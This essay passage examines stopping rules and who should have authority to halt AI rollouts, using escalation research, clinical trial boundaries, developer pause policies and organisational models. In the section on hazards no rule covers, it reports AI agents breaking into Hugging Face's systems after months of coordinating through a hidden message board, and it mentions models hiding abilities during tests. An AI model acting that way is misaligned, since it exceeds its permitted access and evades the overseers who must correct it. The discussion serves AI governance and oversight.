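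Later attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation, because people put more money into the more promising division. They left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice, which may have strengthened the students' attachment to it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the original. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), pooled results from a field that had offered various explanations and examined many possible causes over more than 35 years. Escalation probably depends a good deal on the setting, and no single remedy is likely to remove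 it.

The experiments by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin on failing product launches come closest to an AI rollout. Between 45 and 100 per cent of the managers who took part kept the product going, depending on the condition. The researchers showed the same financial information to 20 academic experts, who all chose to stop.

They also tested five remedies. Better information did little. Asking managers to write their own stopping rule at launch also did little, and some ignored the rule they had written. A new decision-maker was the most effective remedy, followed closely by a predetermined rule that the managers had not devised themselves. Neither removed the tendency completely. For a rollout, this suggests that the product manager should not write the conditions for stopping her own product, and that the company should not rely on her to apply them.

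*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) examined why people continue with a failing project. Its 142 participants, about two-thirds MBA students and the rest mid-level managers, considered an invented company that might spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for trucks. Two years after the launch, the valve's market share was well below forecast because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The market was growing faster than expected, but the company would still do better to sell the equipment and stop. The researchers excluded 12 people who had opposed the launch or would probably have done so. Of the remaining 130, 68 chose to continue.

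Some participants had made the launch decision themselves, knowing that success could speed their promotion. Others had only given anonymous forecasts before their boss decided. Those who had made the decision were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for what each person now believed about the product. The main influence was how good people had thought the product was at the start. Optimists judged the poor market share more kindly, and people gave more weight to any factor on which the news seemed good. After a warning about medical advice, a launch team could do the same without noticing, and decide that the number of returning users matters most.

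Bringing in a new decision-maker helps less if that person already favours the project. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had not made the original choice but preferred it persisted about as much as those who had made it. A manager from another team who has praised the assistant for months therefore does not bring a fresh view. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project, but such a person may be hard to find in a company where everyone uses the product.

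*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) offers some further support for targets set in advance. It compared several remedies and found three most effective: making a bad outcome less threatening, setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the result. *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2021) failed to reproduce the benefit of judging people on how they decided, but this doesn't count against targets.

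Laboratory studies can show that a remedy changes decisions, because researchers give people the same figures and vary one thing at a time, but they can't show how large the effect would be in an AI company. The participants decided alone and had no real money or jobs at risk, while the members of a launch team argue with each other for weeks. Participants in the valve case could also calculate the right answer, because an analyst's report put a value on both options. A team whose chatbot may be giving bad medical advice has no such report. Uncertain evidence is easier to interpret favourably, so a rule fixed in advance may well matter more in a rollout, though these experiments did not test that.

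### How clinical trials stop

Medical researchers have decades of practice in deciding beforehand when to stop a trial. In a large drug trial, a monitoring board of doctors and statisticians reviews the results at planned points, called interim looks. Its members don't run the trial and have no financial stake in the drug. They see how each treatment group is doing, but the doctors treating the patients do not, so an early trend can't influence care. The board compares the results with boundaries that the researchers wrote into the plan before the first patient joined, then recommends whether to continue. The trial's sponsor usually makes the final decision, but it would need a very good reason to reject a recommendation to stop for harm.

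The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s shows what such a board can catch. Doctors were giving heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that this would reduce deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but by the spring of 1989 about 8 per cent of the patients on two of them had died, against 3 per cent of those on a placebo, and the researchers stopped giving both drugs. The board was counting deaths, whereas doctors in ordinary practice could see only the improved heart traces. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o in 2025, when it measured users' approval and had no test for sycophancy.

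Boards need strict boundaries because they check the data more than once. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test for a difference at the usual 5 per cent level, so a single test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If they test five times as the data build up, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. With ten tests it is about 19 per cent. Five tests on separate data would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent, but the chance is lower here because each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

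Statisticians deal with this by setting a stricter threshold for every look. One common method uses the same threshold each time, about 1.6 per cent for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts out extremely strict and relaxes later. At the first of five looks, it stops the trial only for a difference so large that chance would produce it about five times in a million. At the last look, the threshold is about 4 per cent. Both methods keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

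The boundary for stopping a trial for harm may be looser than the boundary for benefit. If a trial stops too early for benefit, doctors may prescribe a useless drug to thousands of people, and early results also tend to exaggerate how well a drug works. A board therefore wants very strong evidence before it declares success. It can stop for harm on weaker evidence, because the patients never agreed to keep taking a drug until it was proven to be killing them. However, stopping too early for harm may mean losing a good drug.

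### Rules for a rollout in four steps

That last drawback is much smaller in an AI rollout. A drug trial that stops seldom starts again, but a company can hold a release for two days and then continue. The company can therefore pause on weaker evidence of harm than a trial would need to stop.

Suppose the invented assistant has a million users and the company plans to release the new version to 1, 5, 25 and then 100 per cent of them. At each of the first three steps, doctors read a fresh random sample of 1,000 medical conversations. The old version gives harmful advice in about 2 conversations per 1,000. The new version may be no worse, or it may be three times as bad. The company has to choose how many harmful conversations in a sample will trigger a hold:

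| Hold if doctors find | Chance of a needless hold over three steps, if the new version is no worse | Chance of a hold at the 1% step, if it is three times as bad | Chance of a hold by the 25% step, if it is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 15% | 71% | 98% |
| 6 or more | 5% | 55% | 91% |

A drug trial would probably need the stricter rule, but five seems the better choice for the assistant. It would delay about one harmless release in seven by a couple of days, but make a bad version considerably less likely to get past the first 10,000 users. The company should make this choice before anyone has read a conversation, because if doctors have already found five, the team will find reasons to raise the limit to six.

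Rare harms need a different calculation, because a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. If the true rate of harm is *p* per user, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So if no cases appear among *n* users, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if none of the first 10,000 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The same calculation gave the earlier figure of 0.6 per cent for 500 test conversations without a failure.

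| Share of users | Number of users | Highest plausible rate if nobody was harmed | People harmed at that rate among a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 | 60 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 0.12 in 10,000 | 12 |

A clean result at the 1 per cent step rules out only rates of serious harm above about 3 in 10,000. If the company would consider 100 seriously harmed users unacceptable, that result can't show that the full release is safe.

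These figures also assume that the company hears of every case. If it learns of only half, the limits double, and the first one becomes 6 in 10,000. Someone who stops taking a blood thinner may have a stroke weeks later and never tell the company what the assistant said. The limits also apply to later users only if the first users resemble them. A company that starts with its most enthusiastic volunteers may learn little about people who are elderly or ill.

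A stopping rule for serious harm should not depend on how often the harm occurs. One confirmed case in which a user was badly hurt after following the assistant's advice could be enough to pause the rollout. Once the rollout reaches 100 per cent, there is no next step to cancel, so the rule has to require a rollback. The company could also keep a random 1 per cent of users on the old version for a few weeks as a comparison group.

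### Stopping conditions at AI developers

Most leading developers have published conditions under which they would stop. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Typically, the company says it will stop if a model gains a dangerous capability before adequate protections are in place. Meta, for example, says it will stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company can't reduce the risk.

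These conditions are much vaguer than the boundaries in a clinical trial. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, but most of the others describe capabilities in words, which Microsoft prefers because it leaves flexibility. The company must therefore judge whether its own model has reached the threshold and whether the protections are adequate, when it has already spent heavily on the model.

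OpenAI had to apply such a condition in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model called Astra, based on evaluations from the previous few days and experts' assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

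The company acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It concluded only later that Astra definitely had, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September. If the company had waited for that conclusion, work below the new security standard could have continued for up to 25 more days. The burden of proof was reversed for Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

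Astra's test results were not the only trigger. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and it later linked this pause to the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved in that incident. The company's statement of 18 August presents the two events together as reasons for slowing down, which makes it easy to credit the Critical threshold with more than it did. The halts had different causes and ended at different times:

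| What OpenAI halted | Why | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Staff reviewed each workload and resumed some under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work resumed after two weeks |
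| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | To secure the training environment and gather more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| Work with Astra below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyber capability | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated separately | Still on hold on 1 September |

None of these statements names the person who ordered a halt. The framework assigns the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying OpenAI informed the administration voluntarily, so the government apparently did not order the delay. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

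This is good evidence that a condition written in advance can stop expensive work within days. It is weaker evidence about staff warnings, because the Astra halt followed test results and expert assessments commissioned by the company. OpenAI also judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough for work to resume, and most of what outsiders know comes from its own posts.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that resembles a clinical boundary more closely. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. But OpenAI doesn't say who decides if the research team thinks the alert is false and the security team disagrees.

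### When rivals keep going

A developer that stops alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both rather pause together than have neither pause. Each still gains an advantage by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue. If that is right, a stopping rule that binds only one company is likely to fail, because the company will break or rewrite it when following it would mean falling behind.

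The clearest test of stopping rules fixed in advance came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI write that the old policy implied Anthropic would pause if it believed risks were unacceptably high, and that the new version removes this language. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from such implied commitments the biggest change in the new policy.

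Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had been slow to act, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

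Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if a careful developer pauses while less careful ones go ahead, the world could become less safe, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report that another of the company's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger very costly protections or a pause. Clinical trials avoid much of this problem by giving the results to people who gain nothing from continuing. Anthropic could have tried the same remedy by using an outside judge, which might have reduced the incentive without removing the pause from the policy.

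At first, Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A real pause would also have signaled danger more credibly than a published report can. They thought that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the problem is collective, and that it could add more unconditional commitments, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

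Williams and Freund became more positive after a closer look. The old promise had always contained an exception, which in the original policy covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version also let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

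They are right that a false promise is worse than none, especially for employees who might rely on it. Anthropic also changed the rule before reaching the higher levels, which is better than changing it with a dangerous model waiting for release. But the change still supports the objection from competition, because staff who had read the old policy as a promise to stop found that the company could withdraw it once it saw what it would lose by stopping.

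Several commitments in the rewritten policy don't depend on rivals. Anthropic must maintain at least its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. If a model could carry out high-stakes sabotage, the company must publish details of the model's capabilities and monitoring. An outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if the cost is comparable. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, by contrast, contains public goals that the company grades itself on and says are not hard commitments. According to Williams and Freund, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even the unconditional requirements. An employee could therefore prove that the company had broken its policy without being able to point to a rule that required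 a halt.

OpenAI's pause six months later suggests that the competition argument is weaker than it seems. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training while its rivals carried on, and it was preparing to release Astra within weeks. A company can evidently sustain a partial pause of that length, but this doesn't show that it could sustain one for a year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the time for tools to coordinate such pacing across companies and countries.

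The argument is even weaker for ordinary products. Keeping the invented assistant at 5 per cent for two days won't let a competitor take the market. An executive who cites competition to reject such a hold should have to say what the company would lose in those two days.

A company can also make its stopping rules harder to drop by applying any change only to the next rollout and showing staff the old wording, the new wording and the reason. This would prevent the most common form of rewriting, in which a team moves the threshold after seeing the result, though it wouldn't stop a determined chief executive.

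### Hazards that no rule covers

Even a stopping rule that staff follow faithfully covers only what someone thought to measure. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the agents behind the Hugging Face incident had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Nobody would have written a rule about that. OpenAI was also concentrating its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run that used tools, so staff could have missed the signs even with a good rule.

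A list of stopping rules can make a warning easier to dismiss if people treat the list as complete. A product manager could truthfully tell a tester who raised a concern that the release has met none of its stopping conditions, without addressing her concern. Adding more conditions helps only a little, because people write each new one in response to the last unexpected problem.

One of the conditions can instead be a named person's judgement. The company could write that the release pauses if its clinical lead believes that continuing may seriously harm users, even if no figure has crossed a threshold. Boards that monitor medical trials work somewhat like this. They treat their statistical boundaries as guidance, and may recommend stopping because of a pattern of side effects that the trial's designers never considered.

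The clinical lead can call a halt even when the numbers look fine, but nobody can use a favourable impression of the release to cancel a halt that the numbers have triggered. This restriction matters because experiments on escalation show that people are poor judges of projects they favour, which is the problem stopping rules were meant to solve. With the restriction in place, her judgement can't prolong a failing release. At worst, she causes a needless delay or fails to act, in which case the other rules still apply.

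If a company makes 12 releases a year and the person who can halt them needlessly holds a third of them for two days each, it loses eight days a year. The company can count those days and decide whether the protection is worth the delay. It should expect some false alarms, because someone who never holds a harmless release is probably waiting for proof of harm before acting.

The person named in the rule should have no bonus tied to the launch and no history of championing the product, and she needs to know enough to recognise a serious problem from nine transcripts. She also has to hear about them. In the invented case, the tester wrote to the launch team, so a clinical lead who wasn't on that list would have heard nothing before nine on Wednesday. The rule should therefore give her name, a deputy's name, and an address where any employee or tester can reach both.

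## Who should have the authority to halt

A company could let only its clinical lead stop a release on her own judgement, or it could give that authority to every employee, to whoever is on duty that day, or to nobody below the chief executive. If more people have it, the company is likely to stop more of the dangerous releases, but it will also delay more of the harmless ones.

| Who can order a halt | What would have to happen before nine on Wednesday | Most likely failure |
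|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The tester cancels the expansion herself | Nobody wants to be the one who does it, or people do it too often |
| A duty officer | The tester reaches the officer and persuades her | The officer misjudges the warning or doesn't answer |
| A safety head with a veto | The warning reaches her and she decides it is worth a veto | It arrives late, or she saves her vetoes for bigger disputes |
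| Top executives only | The warning passes several managers and an executive finds time to read it | A manager softens it, or the executive has already promised the launch |

The duty officer is one person on each shift whom any employee or tester can reach. A safety head holds a permanent senior post, so she will usually know more about the product than the duty officer and find it easier to refuse the head of product. Top executives can weigh a halt against everything else the company is doing, but they are the least likely to have read the transcripts.

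A company can combine these arrangements by limiting how long each person's halt lasts. Any tester could stop an expansion for an hour, the duty officer for a day, and the safety head for as long as the doctors need. Most arguments for letting staff order a halt don't apply to letting them prolong it.

### The argument for wide authority

The case for letting many people order a hold can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

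1. The people who work with a system usually see its problems first.
2. The people who decide on a release have reasons to go ahead.
3. A short hold costs little compared with the harm it may prevent.
4. The company can clear up a false alarm quickly.
5. So many people should be able to order a short hold.

The GPT-4o testers are a good example of staff seeing a problem first. But people can see a problem without understanding it, as OpenAI's engineers did when they noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026. Executives may be the first to hear of some dangers, such as a threat from a foreign government. And seeing a problem first is a reason for staff to report it, but they need the power to stop the release only if their reports tend to arrive late or go unanswered.

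Experiments on failing product launches support the claim that decision-makers have reasons to go ahead. Staff can have such reasons too, especially if they own shares. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post whose author claims no inside knowledge, argues that the researchers who make models more capable often have the highest status in an AI company. If a pause left them without work, they could turn colleagues against it or leave for a rival. A commenter suggests paying employees mainly in money that keeps its value if the company stops this work. The post is about long pauses, and a two-day hold would hardly change the value of anyone's shares. Still, equity gives employees a reason not to use their authority to halt, so a company can't assume that 200 employee shareholders will check its executives.

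Other motives could lead people to halt rollouts too often. An employee might want to delay a rival team, or might sincerely oppose building such systems at all. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the danger of sabotage in a government project. One remedy would be to let staff only request a pause and require a compliance or risk team to review the request quickly. She thinks letting staff pause a rollout immediately is more cautious, and that requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage.

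Halting the invented assistant would do little harm, but that isn't true of every release. Delaying a security fix leaves users exposed. Stopping an agent halfway through a set of payments may leave some suppliers paid twice and others not at all. Even stopping an escalator carries this risk because, as Perez notes, a sudden stop can injure riders. The company should therefore list in advance the cases in which stopping is dangerous, and name someone who knows how to do it safely.

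How quickly staff can rule out a false alarm depends on what the warning is about. If it concerns nine transcripts, two doctors can read them in an afternoon. But if an engineer warns that a model may be hiding its abilities during tests, researchers might need months to find out, and any hold short enough to cause little disruption would end before they finished.

The argument therefore works well for a brief hold on an ordinary expansion, when someone can check the warning in hours or days. It gives much less support to letting any employee cancel a product or stop a training run for a month.

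### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) modelled how the number of people who must approve a project affects an organisation's mistakes. Each person accepts a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with the lower probability *p*₂. They can tell one another only yes or no.

Sah and Stiglitz call an organization a hierarchy if two people must both accept a project before it goes ahead. If each accepts independently with probability *p*, the project goes ahead with probability *p*². In a polyarchy, either can accept it, and a project that one rejects goes to the other, so the probability is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*). A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects, and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones. A company where any employee can stop a release is an extreme hierarchy in this sense, even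 if it is informal, because the release needs everyone's consent.

Suppose each reviewer approves 90 per cent of harmless versions of the assistant and 30 per cent of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Who must approve | Harmless versions that go ahead | Dangerous versions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Either of two reviewers (polyarchy) | 99% | 51% |
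| Both of two reviewers (hierarchy) | 81% | 9% |
| Two of three reviewers | 97% | 22% |
| Both members of a pair, with a second pair as another chance | 96% | 17% |
| A gatekeeper, then a tester who can order a hold, then a new reviewer who can lift it | 89% | 15% |

The hierarchy and the polyarchy produce different results only when the two reviewers disagree. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a release that splits the reviewers is worth making on average. If α is the share of versions that are good, *x*₁ the gain from a good release and *x*₂ the loss from a bad one, the hierarchy is better when

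α*x*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) < (1 − α)*x*₂*p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

If nine versions in ten are harmless, this means requiring both approvals once a dangerous release would do about four times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Bad medical advice to a million people would probably do far more harm than that. But adding approvers would soon block most harmless versions. If ten people each had to approve, only 35 per cent of harmless versions would go ahead.

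Sah and Stiglitz show that mixed structures can do better than one reviewer on both counts, as in the row with two pairs. They also show that enough layers would give perfect screening if reviewing cost nothing. Because reviewing does have a cost, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weighed it against the gains from more evaluation to find the best committee size and number of votes to require.

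The last row of the table applies their reasoning to a hold. If a tester can hold a release that the gatekeeper has approved, and a fresh reviewer decides whether to lift the hold, the share of dangerous versions that go ahead halves from 30 to 15 per cent. Only about one more harmless version in a hundred is blocked. This result depends on the reviewer being fresh. If the gatekeeper decides instead and repeats her earlier judgement, the hold only delays the release, and the shares that go ahead return to 90 per cent of harmless versions and 30 per cent of dangerous ones.

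Appointments matter for a similar reason. Sah and Stiglitz also compared a polyarchy in which each person chooses his own successor with a hierarchy in which the top person chooses his own successor and his subordinate's. The hierarchy more often ends up with two competent people or two incompetent ones. The same risk arises when a chief executive appoints both the head of product and the safety head, because the companies that most need a veto are then likely to have the weakest one.

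They also respond to the objection that a hierarchy can do anything a polyarchy can, since it can always delegate. They reply that this is true only if the person at the top firmly commits not to intervene. If the chief executive can reverse the duty officer's hold within ten minutes, the officer is effectively an adviser.

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance*, tested a related model on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. The way a fund organised its decisions affected both how often it missed good investments and how often it bought bad ones, which is encouraging evidence that the arithmetic applies to real organisations. But declining to buy a share doesn't block a launch that colleagues have worked on for six months, so the study can't show how people use their authority to halt when doing so would annoy their colleagues.

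### The unilateralist's curse

Giving many people the authority to halt a rollout has a drawback even when all of them are sincere. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups whose members can each act alone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The decision then rests with whoever has the most favourable view of publishing, and that person is the most likely to be mistaken.

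In their model, each person estimates the value of an action as its true value plus an independent random error. If one person has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one person gets it wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four people does about 50 per cent of the time.

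Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any one member of a group can prevent something good, as when any of five countries can veto a UN Security Council resolution. The same problem arises if any employee can stop a harmless release. The unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action, which is a reason to let staff pause a release but not cancel it.

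They suggest that the group share its evidence, or that each member discount her own view by asking what she would believe if she were the most pessimistic person in the group and everyone else wanted to go ahead. The members can also let a vote or a single person decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias, because it would no longer matter who held the most extreme opinion. A duty officer also removes this bias and is a more sensible choice, since the company can pick and train her.

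Bostrom and colleagues concede that the unilateralist's curse can be beneficial in groups that already discourage people from acting alone. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If employees rarely use their power to halt a rollout, the company should worry more about employees staying silent than about one of them halting a rollout needlessly.

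### Two hundred people with the authority to stop

Suppose 200 people can halt a release, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of stopping a harmless one. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the release has a real fault and each person has a 2 per cent chance of spotting it, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. The group will almost always find a real fault, even though each member rarely would, but it will also interrupt most harmless releases.

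Both figures hold only if the 200 people judge independently. In practice, many of them look at the same dashboard, read the same summary and ask the same expert. If they work in ten teams of 20, and the members of each team always reach the same conclusion, there are only ten separate judgements. The chance of a mistaken stop falls to about 5 per cent, but the chance of catching a real fault falls to 18 per cent. If all 200 relied on one report, they would do no better than one person. A company that wants to catch more faults should therefore give people different evidence, such as conversations in different languages or complaints from different hospitals, before it adds more people.

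The company could also let all 200 report their concerns to a duty officer who decides. Suppose she orders a hold for 80 per cent of releases with a correct warning and 20 per cent of those with only a mistaken one:

| Arrangement | Needless hold on a harmless release | Hold on a faulty release |
|---|---|---|
| One person who hears from nobody else | 0.5% | 2% |
| 200 people who can each order a hold | 63% | 98% |
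| The same 200 in ten teams, each with one shared view | 5% | 18% |
| 200 people who report to a duty officer | 13% | 79% |

The officer prevents four-fifths of the needless holds but misses a fifth of the faults that someone has found. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless hold does compared with a missed fault.

### The break-even rule

The officer should hold the rollout when the chance that the warning is right is greater than *C*/*H*, where *C* is the cost of a hold, whether or not the warning is right, and *H* is the harm the hold would avert if it is. For example, if holding the assistant for two days costs $2 million and would avert $80 million of harm, she should hold when that chance is above 2.5 per cent. Sah and Stiglitz's condition for a split decision also compares the expected loss from going ahead with the expected gain.

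At a threshold of 2.5 per cent, the officer should hold the rollout even when the warning comes from a tester who has been wrong 19 times out of 20. That standard is far below proof, and nine transcripts from someone with clinical training would surely meet it.

The estimate of harm should include only harm that the hold would prevent. If half the harm would happen anyway, because the 5 per cent of users who already have the new version will keep using it, the break-even point doubles to 5 per cent. The estimates are easy to skew. A product manager who values the harm at $10 million raises the break-even point to 20 per cent, so the company should agree on rough figures before the rollout. Some harms, such as deaths, are hard to value in dollars. For those, the officer can ask herself how many needless two-day delays she would accept to prevent one death.

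The same costs help to choose between the arrangements in the table. If more than about 6 per cent of releases have a serious fault, letting all 200 people order a hold is better than having them report to the duty officer. Below that, the needless holds cost more than the company saves by catching extra faults. These inputs are invented, and a company would need to estimate them from its own records. But it seems reasonable to use the duty officer for routine updates and give more people direct authority over a new kind of model, where serious faults are more likely.

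If people in a company are afraid to object, the fact that nobody has objected is weak evidence that a release is safe. Say an officer initially thinks the tester is as likely to be right as wrong, and then learns that five colleagues have read the transcripts and none wants a hold. If each colleague, judging independently, would have backed the tester 60 per cent of the time when the tester was right and 10 per cent when the tester was wrong, the chance that the tester is right drops to under 2 per cent, which is below the break-even point. But if they are afraid of annoying the launch team, each might have backed the tester only 20 per cent of the time even when the tester was right, and the chance then drops only to about 36 per cent.

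### The andon cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault pulls a rope called the andon cord. This lights a signal and calls a team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops automatically when the car reaches the end of the work station, unless the two of them have fixed the problem and the leader has cancelled the signal.

Hastings-Woodhouse and Rosenbacke and colleagues both offer the cord as a model for AI, but their descriptions leave out the short delay before production stops. The delay is important because it lets a worker who is unsure pull the cord without having to decide that the whole factory should stop, and most false alarms take a few seconds of a team leader's time. The worker also doesn't need anyone's agreement, because the line stops unless somebody acts to keep it running.

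A staged rollout can work the same way, with the next expansion corresponding to the end of the work station. The tester's message at two on Tuesday would alert the duty officer, and the release would stay at 5 per cent while people looked at the transcripts. If nobody had cleared the signal by nine on Wednesday, the release system would cancel the expansion.

The method depends on having time before the next step. After general release there may be no next step, and an agent deleting files can do a lot of damage in the minutes it takes a team leader to arrive. Those cases need an immediate stop.

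Toyota's workers also have an advantage over AI testers. A door that doesn't fit is easy to recognise, and the team leader can usually see it too, whereas people may disagree for days about whether a chatbot's tone is dangerous.

### Stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon

Many hazardous industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had such a policy, but nobody used it to stop work on the well on 20 April 2010, the day the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people.

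A few hours before the explosion, the crew tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure readings were wrong for a sealed well, but experienced members of the crew found an explanation for them and accepted the test. To stop the job, someone would have had to notice the readings, understand them and reject the explanation of people who knew more about drilling. Permission to stop doesn't help much with that, but a second specialist whose job was to challenge the test might have helped.

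In 2013 the US offshore regulator made stop-work authority compulsory, which means that anyone on a facility can stop work that creates an imminent danger, and the people told to stop must do so immediately. The regulator also required each operator to make clear who has "ultimate work authority". Work resumes when that person decides that the danger has passed or never existed. On the Deepwater Horizon, the captain and the manager of the drilling installation had divided command between them, which caused confusion in the emergency.

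The rule therefore lets anyone stop the work but gives one person the decision to restart it. This resembles the best combination in the calculations above, except that this person may also have ordered the work. The rule also covers only imminent danger, which a tester with nine transcripts could hardly show, so an AI company that copied the wording would exclude many of the warnings it most needs.

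### Why workers do not stop work

Other workers have also left their authority to stop work unused, as the Deepwater Horizon crew did. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) drew on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It found that whether workers stop an unsafe task depends on the circumstances as well as their own willingness. According to a later summary in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), workers worried about how others would react, whether they would be believed and whether their jobs were secure. They also disagreed about how dangerous a task was. A written policy helped because they could cite it as their reason for stopping.

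Trade publications give similar accounts. A safety specialist told SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, that people hesitate to stop work because they are new to the job or the crew, feel intimidated, or hear from colleagues that they have always done it this way. JPT's *Reinforcing Stop-Work Authority the Right Way*, a column for petroleum engineers, says that many front-line employees stay reluctant to stop a job no matter how often managers tell them they may. A new contractor testing an AI model on a contract that ends in a month would have most of these reasons to hesitate.

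Some companies reward employees for stopping work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* describes one that has about 30 stop-work incidents a year and gives employees who use the authority well a company currency and recognition by email. The number of incidents is evidence that staff believe they may stop work, but it doesn't measure how many stops prevented an injury.

Havinga and colleagues instead watched people at work, and one of them rode with six repair crews during a three-month study of a water company. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew with better equipment or more people. They found this easy when they could treat it as the best way to get the job done, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision. Safety procedures made them consider stopping but seldom led them to stop. If a crew couldn't follow a procedure at a site, the next crew probably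 couldn't either, so handing over the job seemed pointless.

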